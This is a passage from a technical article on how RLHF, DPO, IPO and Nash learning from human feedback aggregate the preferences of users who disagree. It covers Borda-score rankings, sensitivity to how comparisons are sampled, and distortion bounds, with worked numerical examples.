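Rescaling each type's rewards to run from 0 for its worst response to 1 for its best also avoids any assumption about noise. But with only two responses, this gives every preference the same strength, so the average becomes a majority vote. In the case of the offended minority, $y_2$ would win by 0.9 to 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, only require utilities to lie between 0 and 1, as Gölz and colleagues do, so they still need one $\kappa$ for everyone.

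### Unequal weights

Shirali and colleagues say that weighting people unequally needs a strong justification, but they accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. Their proposition allows unequal weights, because adding a constant to each person's reward doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks policies, whatever the weights are.

Even treating users equally may require some reweighting, because the people who label data are not a random sample of the people who use the model. In the offended-minority case, $y_1$ has the higher average reward as long as the minority's weight is above 4.5%. If the minority made up only 4% of the labelers instead of 10%, a simple average over labelers would favor $y_2$. Unknown choice noise complicates this correction, because if a group's members choose half as sharply as everyone else, doubling the group's weight only offsets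 that difference.

### The worst-off type

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument for max-min reward in this literature. It starts from the egalitarian principle that society should maximize the utility of its worst-off member, and observes that a single reward model neglects minorities. In one experiment, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42%. By the minority's standards, the policy trained on a single reward at this ratio beat the starting model in 45% of comparisons, while the max-min policy beat it in 60%. The max-min policy also did slightly better by the majority's standards, winning 57.5% of comparisons against the single-reward policy's 55.1%.

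This is good evidence against fitting one reward to pooled choices. It provides little evidence about how max-min compares with the average, because none of the baselines learned the two rewards separately and then averaged them.

The method also needs to compare reward levels across groups, which choices cannot reveal. At each step it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and improves the policy for that group. Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the zero point of a reward model, so which group counts as worst off is partly an accident of training. A developer could fix the zero by choosing an anchor response, such as a refusal to answer, and assuming that it leaves everyone equally well off. Aouad and colleagues include a similar outside option in their model. But the result then depends on the anchor. In the two-type example, if $y_1$ is the anchor, type B's reward for $y_2$ is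 −2, so max-min chooses $y_1$. If $y_2$ is the anchor, type A's reward for $y_1$ is −3, so max-min chooses $y_2$. When there are only two responses, max-min chooses the anchor if any type prefers it.

Still, the proposition rules out max-min because the data lack information, which doesn't show that the distribution of welfare is unimportant. d'Aspremont and Gevers say explicitly that the invariance premise builds in utilitarianism's indifference to distribution. They also doubt that it is natural to allow comparisons of gains between people but not of levels. Halpern and colleagues give a simple case in which one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but many people would choose the first. Anyone who would has a reason to collect information about how well off people are, which comparisons between responses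 will not provide.

### Targets defined by choices

Shirali and colleagues also concede that people may sometimes have no reward function, in which case the target would have to be defined in terms of choice probabilities. One such target is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses such that a response drawn from it beats one drawn from any other distribution at least half the time, as judged by a random user. If one response beats every other, the lottery always picks it. A maximal lottery exists even if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it then mixes responses. Nash learning from human feedback trains policies toward this target.

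Maximal lotteries depend only on population win rates, so anonymous comparisons are enough to find them and no one has to compare rewards between people. However, how strongly people feel has little effect on the result. Because $y_2$ wins most comparisons, the lottery always chooses it, and the offended minority loses again.

A defender can reply that giving everyone one vote is a reasonable way to treat people who disagree, but win rates from noisy choices don't quite do that, because they give decisive people more weight. Suppose 60% of users prefer $y_1$ but pick it only 55% of the time, while the other 40% prefer $y_2$ and pick it 95% of the time. Then $y_2$ wins 65% of comparisons, even though most users prefer $y_1$. The average reward also gives decisive people more weight, but with win rates no one's influence can exceed a full vote.

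## What DPO converges to when users differ

Like a maximal lottery, the policy that DPO learns depends on users only through the population win rates. The derivation of DPO goes wrong for users who differ because it needs every pair of responses to satisfy

$$\sum_u w_u\,\sigma(\Delta_u)=\sigma\Big(\sum_u w_u\,\Delta_u\Big),$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the lead of one response over the other in type $u$'s rewards. The left-hand side is the actual win rate, and the right-hand side is the one in DPO's derivation.

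The two sides are equal if every type has the same lead, and in a few other special cases. In general they differ, because the logistic curve is not a straight line. Take two equally common types whose leads are 1 and 5. They choose the better response 73.1% and 99.3% of the time, so that response wins 86.2% of pooled comparisons, and DPO estimates a lead of 1.83. The average lead is 3, which corresponds to a win rate of 95.3%. DPO underestimates the average lead whenever types prefer the same response by different amounts. When types disagree about which response is better, the estimate can also have the wrong sign, as in the example of the offended minority.

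With more than two responses, the rewards DPO converges to have no general formula, but their order follows a simple rule.

### Deriving the ranking

Fix a prompt, and let $D(y)$ be the probability that the developer's sampling procedure produces response $y$. Suppose the two responses in each pair are independent draws from $D$. With unlimited data, the DPO loss is then

$$-\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim D}\Big[P(y\succ y')\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)+P(y'\succ y)\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y')-\hat r(y)\big)\Big],$$

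where $P$ is the population win rate and $\hat r$ is the policy's induced reward. If the lead $\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')$ grows slightly, the loss on that pair changes at the rate $\sigma(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))-P(y\succ y')$, which is the predicted win rate minus the observed one. Raising $\hat r(y)$ increases the lead of $y$ over all its opponents at once. At the minimum, these effects must cancel, so for every response $y$

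$$\sum_{y'}D(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'}D(y')\,P(y\succ y').$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, its chance of beating an alternative drawn from $D$. The left-hand side is the same chance according to the fitted reward. So DPO reproduces each response's overall win rate, even if it can't reproduce the response's win rate against each opponent. In the earlier example, A beat both B and C 70% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, DPO's fitted win rates for A were 64% against B and 76% against C, which also average 70%.

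Let $G(t)=\sum_{y'}D(y')\,\sigma(t-\hat r(y'))$, so the left-hand side above is $G(\hat r(y))$. Because $G$ is strictly increasing and is the same function for every response, DPO's induced reward ranks responses by Borda score in the limit of infinite data.

The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, whose 18th-century election rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for reward models trained on pooled comparisons, the first step of RLHF. They state it for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeler was. Shirali and colleagues adapted it to DPO and to non-uniform sampling distributions. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO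 and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, trace the underlying mathematics to a 2009 proof by Anderson and colleagues that the Bradley-Terry and Borda rankings agree when every voter submits a complete ranking.

The proof requires a policy that can adjust each response's induced reward separately, which a real language model can only approximate. The loss must also have a minimum. It has none if, for example, one response wins every comparison, because raising that response's reward always lowers the loss. If users follow the Bradley-Terry model, each response has some chance of being chosen, so no response can win every comparison with unlimited data, but one can in a finite dataset. Holliday and colleagues found that 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of preferences in CoVal, a dataset from OpenAI, met the condition for a minimum.

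The match with the Borda score also depends on drawing responses independently. If developers choose which responses to pair, for instance by matching them on length, each response may be compared with a different mix of others. $G$ then differs between responses, and DPO's ranking may not follow the Borda score.

### IPO uses the Borda score openly

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), a direct loss, as an alternative to DPO because of concerns about overfitting. If a response wins all its recorded comparisons with another, DPO pushes its lead towards infinity, however large $\beta$ is. This happens easily in small samples, since a response that wins 80% of the time has a 51% chance of winning all of three comparisons.

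IPO replaces the reward in the RLHF objective with the Borda score $B(y)$. Its solution is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{B(y)/\beta}.$$

Because $B$ lies between 0 and 1, the KL penalty still constrains the policy even when people are unanimous. Developers can find the policy above without calculating Borda scores, by minimizing a squared error averaged over all the labels. This pulls the difference between the winner's and loser's log ratios to the reference policy towards $1/(2\beta)$.

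IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, so users who differ do not break its derivation. It is consistent for the target it states, but that target is not the average reward. In the case of the offended minority, with equal sampling and $\beta=0.1$, IPO gives the offensive response 65% of the time, compared with 92% for DPO. (The same $\beta$ is a stronger penalty in IPO, where it is weighed against a probability and not a reward.)

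As this example shows, IPO and DPO rank responses in the same order but space them differently. Holliday and colleagues show that the spacing matters when DPO is treated as a voting rule. If another labeler joins and ranks a response first, that response's probability should not fall. A rule that weights responses exponentially by their total Borda points has this property, because the new labeler's top choice gains the most points. DPO can violate it, so calling DPO "Borda voting" is accurate only for the ranking.

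### Short, medium and long summaries

The Borda score can be written as an average over types, which makes it easier to compare with the average reward:

$$B(y)=\sum_u w_u\,\varphi_u\big(r_u(y)\big),\qquad \varphi_u(t)=\sum_{y'}D(y')\,\sigma\big(t-r_u(y')\big).$$

The average reward uses $r_u(y)$ itself, while the Borda score first uses $\varphi_u$ to compress it into the range from 0 to 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people always chose the response they preferred, $\varphi_u$ would give $y$'s percentile among the sampled alternatives.

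Shirali and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three equally common types of user who judge summaries by length. Type A strongly prefers long summaries, type B strongly prefers short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones. The table assumes uniform sampling, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's reward | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's reward | 4 | 1 | 0 |
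| Type C's reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda score | 49.9% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| Probability under the optimal policy | 49.1% | 1.8% | 49.1% |
| Probability under DPO | 31.9% | 36.2% | 31.9% |

Medium has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score. Types B and C each prefer medium to long by 1 point and choose it 73.1% of the time, which is 23.1 percentage points above an even split. Type A prefers long by 3 points and chooses medium only 4.7% of the time, which is 45.3 percentage points below an even split. The two gains total 46.2 percentage points, slightly more than the loss, so medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons with long. Its average reward is still lower than long's because type A's 3-point preference for long exceeds the other two types' combined 2-point preference for medium. Medium also wins 50.3% of its comparisons with short, which type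 B prefers by 3 points while types A and C each prefer medium by 1.

With these numbers the Borda scores are almost tied, and DPO's larger error is that it barely distinguishes between responses that the optimal policy separates sharply. Medium's lead grows if people choose more decisively. If everyone were three times as decisive, medium would win 63.5% of its comparisons with either of the other two, although the order of the average rewards would be the same.

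Medium is the wrong answer only if the target is the average reward. Two of the three types prefer it to long, and two prefer it to short, so it would win a majority vote against either. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring compromise responses that no group strongly objects to, and they mention the classic criticism that it favors bland responses over distinctive ones. No type strongly prefers medium, but none ranks it last, so anyone who thinks a policy should avoid answers some users would rate lowest may prefer DPO's result.

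Siththaranjan and colleagues also see both harm and benefit in compressing extreme rewards. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid program for low-income students. Training on pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, although a minority badly needs the information. But they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

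Experiments with trained models agree with the theory. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the options are numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 has a utility equal to its value for every labeler. From 0.8 upwards, an option's utility is twice its value for a random half of labelers and zero for the rest, so its average utility still equals its value. Option 1 therefore has the highest average utility, but its Borda score is only 55%, the same as option 0.45. The utilities their model learned closely followed the Borda scores, not the averages.

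Shirali and colleagues tested DPO on a toy problem with 40 responses arranged in a circle and three equally common user types. Each prompt had a position on the circle. One type's favorite response was at that position, and the other two types' favorites were 10 steps away on either side. The average reward was highest near the two outer favorites, but DPO favored the responses in the middle, and its ranking largely matched the Borda scores.

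Real labels also provide some evidence. HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, combines comparisons where people chose the more helpful response with comparisons where they chose the more harmless one. Training a reward model without telling it which instruction the labeler had is like training one without telling it the labeler's type. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then checked how often they scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness, 3.7% for harmlessness and 25.1% for both. Pooling therefore produced a compromise that matches neither instruction. But they did not train a model on the average of the two rewards, which might also have scored some harmful answers above safe ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 25.1% comes from Borda aggregation.

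### The ranking depends on which responses developers sample

The sampling distribution affects the size of the leads that DPO learns, and it can also change the ranking, because a response's Borda score depends on its opponents. The optimal policy does not depend on the sampling distribution.

In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types have these rewards:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
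|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The types disagree strongly about $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the pooled comparisons between them are nearly even: $y_2$ wins 50.2% of the time. Against $y_3$, however, $y_1$ wins 57.5% of the time and $y_2$ only 52.0%. $y_2$ has the higher average because type B likes it so much, but type B would choose it over $y_3$ almost every time even if it liked it less. Each comparison with $y_3$ therefore helps $y_1$ more than $y_2$. Suppose developers sample $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally often and vary the share of $y_3$:

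| Share of $y_3$ in the sampling | Borda score of $y_1$ | Borda score of $y_2$ | DPO's lead of $y_1$ over $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.05% | 50.14% | −0.004 |
| 0.04 | 50.20% | 50.18% | +0.001 |
| 1/3 (uniform) | 52.4% | 50.7% | +0.07 |

The order reverses when the share passes 3.7%. These scores assume unlimited data with every pair covered, so collecting more comparisons would not help. The reversal between 0.02 and 0.04 hardly changes the policy, because both leads are close to zero. But under uniform sampling, with $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, DPO makes $y_1$ about twice as likely as $y_2$, while the optimal policy makes $y_2$ about 150 times as likely. Leaving out $y_3$ does not fix the error, because DPO then puts $y_2$ first with a lead of only 0.008 instead of 0.5.

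The Borda order also depends on how sharply people choose. If everyone chose half as sharply, $y_2$ would have the higher Borda score under uniform sampling, 52.3% to 51.3%. The difference in average reward would halve but keep its sign.

None of this happens when a single reward explains the win rates. That reward then predicts every pair correctly, so it minimizes the loss whatever the sampling distribution. The converse also holds, and it follows from the condition for the minimum. If the same $\hat r$ satisfied

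$$\sum_{y'}D(y')\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)-P(y\succ y')\Big]=0$$

for every distribution $D$, each bracket would have to be zero, which means that the win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call the independence from sampling fragile for this reason.

They also work out how much resampling can change the ranking. Their theorems are about IPO, but they also apply to DPO because both methods rank by Borda score. In some populations, one response wins or ties against every other in a majority vote, yet it can be ranked anywhere except last, depending on the sampling distribution. Resampling can't change the ranking if the win rates are strongly transitive. This means that responses can be ordered so that each beats every later one at least half the time, and whenever $a$ comes before $b$ and $b$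 before $c$, $a$ beats $c$ at least as often as $a$ beats $b$ and at least as often as $b$ beats $c$. The $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ example fails this test because $y_2$ comes first and $y_1$ second, but $y_1$ beats $y_3$ more often than $y_2$ does.

The three summaries satisfy strong transitivity, so medium has the highest Borda score under every sampling distribution that includes all three lengths. Because the ranking is the same under all of these distributions, better sampling can't correct it if it is wrong.

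During training, developers often collect new comparisons on the latest model's responses, which changes the sampling distribution, and they sometimes also use that model as the new reference policy. Small errors can then accumulate. In the summaries example, each round of DPO at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of medium over either alternative by 1.14. If every round starts from the previous round's policy, medium's share rises from a third to 64% after ten rounds and approaches 100% with more rounds.

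Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of collapse onto the top-ranked response occurs whenever preferences satisfy a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity. If majorities instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy can oscillate indefinitely over repeated rounds. Their simulations with human quality ratings of model responses showed both collapse and oscillation. Keeping a fixed reference policy and mixing in responses from a fixed source make oscillation less likely, but they do not turn the Borda ranking into a ranking by average reward.

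### How often do the rankings differ in practice?

Shirali and colleagues used opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center to check whether such cases arise outside constructed examples. They analyzed 1,519 questions with at least three answer options from 19 surveys. They divided users into three types by party leaning, which were Republican, Democratic and neither. The surveys don't ask people to compare options in pairs, so the researchers inferred each group's rewards from the share of the group that picked each answer. They assumed that an answer's share is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, so the reward equals the logarithm of the share plus a constant. If 40% of a group picks one answer and 20% picks another, the first would win two thirds of that group's comparisons between them.

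With these rewards, they calculated the Borda ranking under uniform sampling and searched for the smallest change in the sampling distribution that would alter the ranking. They measured the change by total variation distance, the amount of probability you have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Some change in sampling altered the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136 (9%). In half of the 306 cases, a distance of less than 0.23 was enough, which Shirali and colleagues call modest. With four options, a distance of 0.23 is equivalent to raising one option's share from 25% to 48%. That would be a big change for a survey designer, but it is small for a language model, since changing the prompt template or the sampling temperature can alter the probabilities of particular responses by much more.

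For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a car. Under uniform sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although every group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. It was the most common answer among Republicans and the second most common among people who leaned towards neither party. Changing the sampling distribution by 0.2 was enough to produce a different Borda winner.

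Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda ranking and the average-reward ranking agreed on most questions, possibly because the groups often gave similar answers.

The agreement may partly reflect how the analysis defines types. It treats each party group as if all its members had the same rewards and differed only by chance, so a group in which half the members love an option and half hate it looks the same as a group of people who are indifferent. Dividing the population more finely could reveal more disagreement between the two rankings. The logarithm also makes the average reward sensitive to rare answers. An option that 1% of a group picks gets a reward 0.69 lower than one that 2% picks, and in a small group that difference can depend on a few respondents. The analysis suggests that sampling can affect rankings of real opinions, but it is less useful as an estimate of how often DPO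 misranks a chatbot's responses.

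## How large DPO's error is, from none to the worst case

The Borda ranking agreed with the average-reward ranking on most Pew questions. Whether the two agree depends on how far the types' reward differences spread over the bend in the logistic curve. DPO's error can be zero, but it can also leave users with almost none of the utility that a better policy would give them.

### When DPO learns the right policy

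DPO recovers the optimal policy exactly if the types' rewards differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the response, so that $r_u(x,y)=r(x,y)+c_u(x)$. This term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so all types choose with the same probabilities. The pooled choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r$, which differs from the average reward only by a term that doesn't depend on the response. This condition is very restrictive because it requires all types to have the same preferences.

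DPO is also nearly right if the types disagree but all their leads are small. Around zero, the logistic function is

$$\sigma(t)=\frac12+\frac t4-\frac{t^3}{48}+\dots$$

The first two terms form a straight line, and averaging a straight line over users gives its value at the average lead. The error comes from the cubic term. Let $m$ be the mean of the types' leads and $V$ their variance. If the leads are symmetric around $m$, the expansion gives a learned lead of about $m(1-V/4)$. For the two types with leads of 1 and 5, DPO's estimate was 39% too low. If their leads were 0.1 and 0.5, DPO would learn 0.297 instead of 0.3, an error of 1%.

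Gölz and colleagues describe an older voting model in which each person votes for an option with probability equal to its utility. This relationship is linear everywhere, so the number of votes is an unbiased estimate of total utility. Pairwise choices come close to this only when they are very noisy, and learning from noisy choices takes many comparisons. Estimating a lead of 0.3 with a standard error of 10% of the lead takes about 4,500 comparisons of the pair, while a lead of 3 takes about 250.

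### When DPO gets only the ranking right

If every type prefers $y$ to $y'$, then every type is more likely to choose $y$ than $y'$ over any third response. So $y$ has the higher Borda score under every sampling distribution, and DPO ranks it higher. If all types rank all responses in the same order, DPO's whole ranking is correct, though the leads may be wrong, as with the leads of 1 and 5.

Like the Borda result, this guarantee holds only if the policy can adjust each response separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a restricted reward class can reverse even a unanimous preference. Suppose the reward can only be a multiple of a response's length, the responses are 1, 2 and 10 paragraphs long, and everyone prefers two paragraphs to one, and one to ten. The two comparisons with the ten-paragraph response have much larger length differences, so they dominate the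 loss. The fitted reward therefore favors shorter responses and ranks one paragraph above two.

DPO also gets the ranking right if people's deviations from the average reward are independent and identically distributed across responses. Write a user's reward as $r_u(y)=\bar r(y)+\varepsilon_u(y)$. The difference between two deviations, $\eta$, then has the same symmetric distribution for every pair, and the win rate is

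$$P(y\succ y')=g\big(\bar r(y)-\bar r(y')\big),\qquad g(m)=\mathbb E_\eta[\sigma(m+\eta)].$$

Because $g$ is increasing and the same for every pair, a response with a higher average reward has a higher Borda score. This holds even when people disagree strongly, as long as they disagree equally about every response.

DPO can rank responses incorrectly if one is more divisive than the others. Suppose everyone gives $y_1$ a reward of 1 and $y_3$ a reward of 0, while rewards for $y_2$ are normally distributed with mean 1.3 and standard deviation 4. Although $y_2$ has the highest average reward, it beats $y_3$ only 62% of the time, while $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 73% of the time. Under uniform sampling, the Borda score of $y_1$ is 56.8% and that of $y_2$ is 54.8%, so DPO puts $y_1$ first. Disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%, which lowers the score of a divisive response with a high average reward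 and raises the score of one with a low average.

### How disagreement shrinks the leads

If leads are normally distributed, a simple formula shows how much DPO shrinks them. The logistic curve is close to the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ once their slopes at zero match: $\sigma(t)\approx\Phi\big(t\sqrt{\pi/8}\big)$. Averaging $\Phi$ over a normal distribution gives another $\Phi$ with a flatter slope. Converting back to the logistic function gives

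$$\mathbb E_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]\approx\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi V/8}}\right).$$

The fraction on the right approximates the lead that DPO learns for the pair. With $m=1$ and $V=4$, the fraction is about 0.62, and the exact lead is 0.61. The preferred response wins 65% of comparisons instead of 73%.

If $V$ is the same for every pair, all leads shrink by roughly the same factor. Multiplying every reward by 0.62 has the same effect on the policy as dividing $\beta$ by 0.62, so if the developer sets $\beta=0.1$, DPO learns approximately the policy that is optimal at $\beta=0.16$. The developer could correct this by lowering $\beta$, but would have to know $V$.

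The correction is harder if disagreement varies from prompt to prompt. Then DPO shrinks leads most, and stays closest to the reference policy, on the prompts where people disagree most. Noise has a similar effect. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) considers people who share a reward but choose more randomly on some prompts than on others. Binary choices alone cannot separate this noise, or differences in sharpness between users, from the size of the rewards.

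Their method also estimates a relative scale for each prompt from annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer the winner. A version of it won 68% and 65% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on two sets of test prompts, as judged by a reward model. But that version also added margins and corrected for response length, so the results don't isolate the benefit of the scale.

The normal formula never changes the sign of a lead, but skewed disagreement can reverse it. In the offended-minority case, the average lead of $y_2$ is −0.6 and the variance is 10.9. The formula gives a learned lead of −0.26, but the actual learned lead is +0.24.

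### Bounding the damage

Gölz and colleagues measure how bad the result can be using *distortion*, a concept from voting theory. For a given population, it is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns. A distortion of 2 means users get half the average utility they could have had. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations, with unlimited data.

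As before, utilities lie between 0 and 1 and all users share the same sharpness $\kappa$. At $\kappa=4.6$, a user chooses a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 about 1% of the time.

The main idea is to trap the logistic curve between straight lines, because averages pass through straight lines unchanged. Let $d$ be the difference between a user's utilities for two responses. For $d$ between 0 and 1, the curve $\sigma(\kappa d)$ lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope $\kappa/4$. It lies above the chord joining its values at 0 and 1, which has slope $c=\sigma(\kappa)-\frac12$. For negative $d$, the tangent and the chord swap roles. Since $c\le\kappa/4$ and utilities are never negative, in both cases

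$$\sigma\big(\kappa(u(y_1)-u(y_2))\big)-\frac12\;\le\;\frac\kappa4\,u(y_1)-c\,u(y_2).$$

Averaging over users replaces the left-hand side with the population win rate minus one half, and the utilities on the right with average utilities $U(y_1)$ and $U(y_2)$. If $y_1$ wins at least half of its comparisons with $y_2$, the right-hand side can't be negative, so

$$\frac{U(y_2)}{U(y_1)}\le\frac{\kappa}{4c}=\frac\kappa2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

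This bound, which we call $\rho$, is close to 1 when $\kappa$ is small, because the curve is then nearly straight, and close to $\kappa/2$ when $\kappa$ is large. So a response that wins a majority vote against the best response provides at least $1/\rho$ of the best response's average utility.

No method can guarantee a distortion below $\rho$ if each user gives only one comparison, because populations with different best responses can produce identical data. With several comparisons per user, the limit still applies to DPO without a KL penalty and to other methods that avoid responses which lose to every other response. A method that uses the links between one user's comparisons might do better.

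Without a KL penalty, DPO always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most $\rho^2$, which is of order $\kappa^2$, and at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) has since lowered the upper bound to $2\rho$, which is about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, so the upper and lower bounds are then nearly equal. This result weights all opposing responses equally, but it extends to unequal sampling because adding identical copies of a response has the same effect as sampling it more often.

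The new bound is lower than $\rho^2$ only when $\kappa$ is above about 3.8, so the table uses whichever is smaller.

| $\kappa$ | Chance of choosing the worst over the best | Lowest possible guarantee, $\rho$ | Borda's distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 4.69 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 10.00 |

Developers sometimes collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a reward to such labels ranks responses by the number of majority votes they win, the Copeland rule. Alipour and Goyal prove that Copeland also has a distortion of at most $2\rho$. They show that any rule that always picks a single winner from win margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about $\frac58\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large. Reaching $\kappa/2$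 from such data therefore requires choosing the response partly at random.

### With a KL limit

In practice the policy has to stay near the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues limit the KL divergence instead of penalizing it, and show that each penalty strength corresponds to some limit. They compare the learned policy with the best policy within the same limit. Under this comparison, the distortion of DPO and RLHF can grow exponentially in $\kappa$.

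Their example has three responses, and nearly everyone likes $c$ best. It is easiest to follow with numbers, so take $\kappa=10$:

| | Share | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.95% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both $a$ and $b$ lose to $c$ almost every time, but $b$ wins 0.050% of these comparisons and $a$ only 0.035%. If nearly all comparisons involve $c$, then $b$ gets the higher Borda score, although $a$ beats it 73% of the time when people compare the two directly. This does harm only if the policy can't answer $c$. Suppose the reference policy almost never produces $c$ and splits the rest of its probability between $a$ and $b$. The KL limit then restricts the policy to $a$ and $b$, and DPO chooses $b$. The average utility of $b$ is about 0.00045 and that of $a$ is 0.1, so the distortion is 220.

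This example requires an extreme mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. For $b$ to come out ahead, $a$ and $b$ must each make up less than about one in 3,100 of the responses sampled for comparison, even though the reference policy produces almost only $a$ and $b$. Developers who sample comparisons from the reference policy avoid this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when comparisons are sampled this way.

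### Sampling related pairs

If developers choose which responses to pair instead of drawing them independently, DPO's distortion has no upper bound, even without a KL limit. The proof builds a chain of responses that get worse on average, although each one beats the one before it. Take three equally common types with $\kappa=5$:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average utility | Wins against the previous response |
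|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | |
| Response 2 | 0 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| Response 3 | 0.214 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.305 | 52.3% |

At each step, a type with the highest utility for the current response loses all of it, and the other two types each gain less than half that amount. The next response still wins a narrow majority of comparisons because the curve is flatter at the large loss than at the small gains. The chain can continue until the average utility is arbitrarily close to zero. If developers almost always compare neighboring responses, DPO fits these narrow wins and ranks the last response first.

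Gölz and colleagues apply this concern to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The site samples new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent draws. The result shows that this kind of sampling could be very harmful, but not that real votes form such a chain.

### Nash learning from human feedback

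Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) in 2024. It treats training as a game between two policies instead of giving each response a score. Each policy writes a response to the prompt, and its payoff is the probability that a random user prefers its response to the other's. NLHF looks for a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. Without a KL limit, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

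*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes NLHF training in two stages. Developers first fit a preference model, which predicts how often people prefer one response to another. They then train a policy towards the equilibrium of the game, with a KL penalty on both players. The second stage is harder than in RLHF because it requires solving a min-max problem instead of maximizing a fixed reward. In an early summarization experiment, an NLHF policy won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF policy. This result provides little evidence about average utility because NLHF trains for win rate.

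NLHF has a distortion of at most $\rho$. Its game is symmetric, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The straight-line inequality then bounds the ratio of the two policies' average utilities by $\rho$. This bound matches the best possible guarantee, with or without a KL limit and however developers sample pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

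NLHF avoids DPO's failure in the three-response example because it uses the direct win rate between $a$ and $b$. DPO has to fit all the win rates with a single reward, so it fits the rarely compared pair poorly. With limited data, though, NLHF also has trouble with rare pairs. At the sampling rates where $b$ overtakes $a$, only about one in five million comparisons would be between the two.

The guarantee improves if people mostly agree on their favorite response. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) compare the average utility if everyone received their own favorite response with the average under the best single policy. Their theorem implies that NLHF falls short of the best single policy by at most $\rho-1$ times the difference between these averages. At $\kappa=4.6$, if the averages are 0.90 and 0.85, NLHF falls short by at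 most 0.07.

NLHF has also been extended to systems that know which groups a user belongs to. The extended method gives different users different policies. As the data grow, it achieves a distortion of at most $\rho$ in every group at once, even when the groups overlap. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, its average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. The experiment shows that NLHF's losses can be much smaller than the worst case, but the extension doesn't help a developer who needs one policy for everyone.

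### Why a good ratio is not consistency

Given enough data, a consistent loss would reach a distortion of 1 for every population. NLHF guarantees only a distortion of $\rho$, and more data doesn't remove the shortfall. In the three-summaries example, the medium summary narrowly beats both the short and the long one, so without a KL penalty NLHF always gives the medium one, even though it has the lowest average reward.

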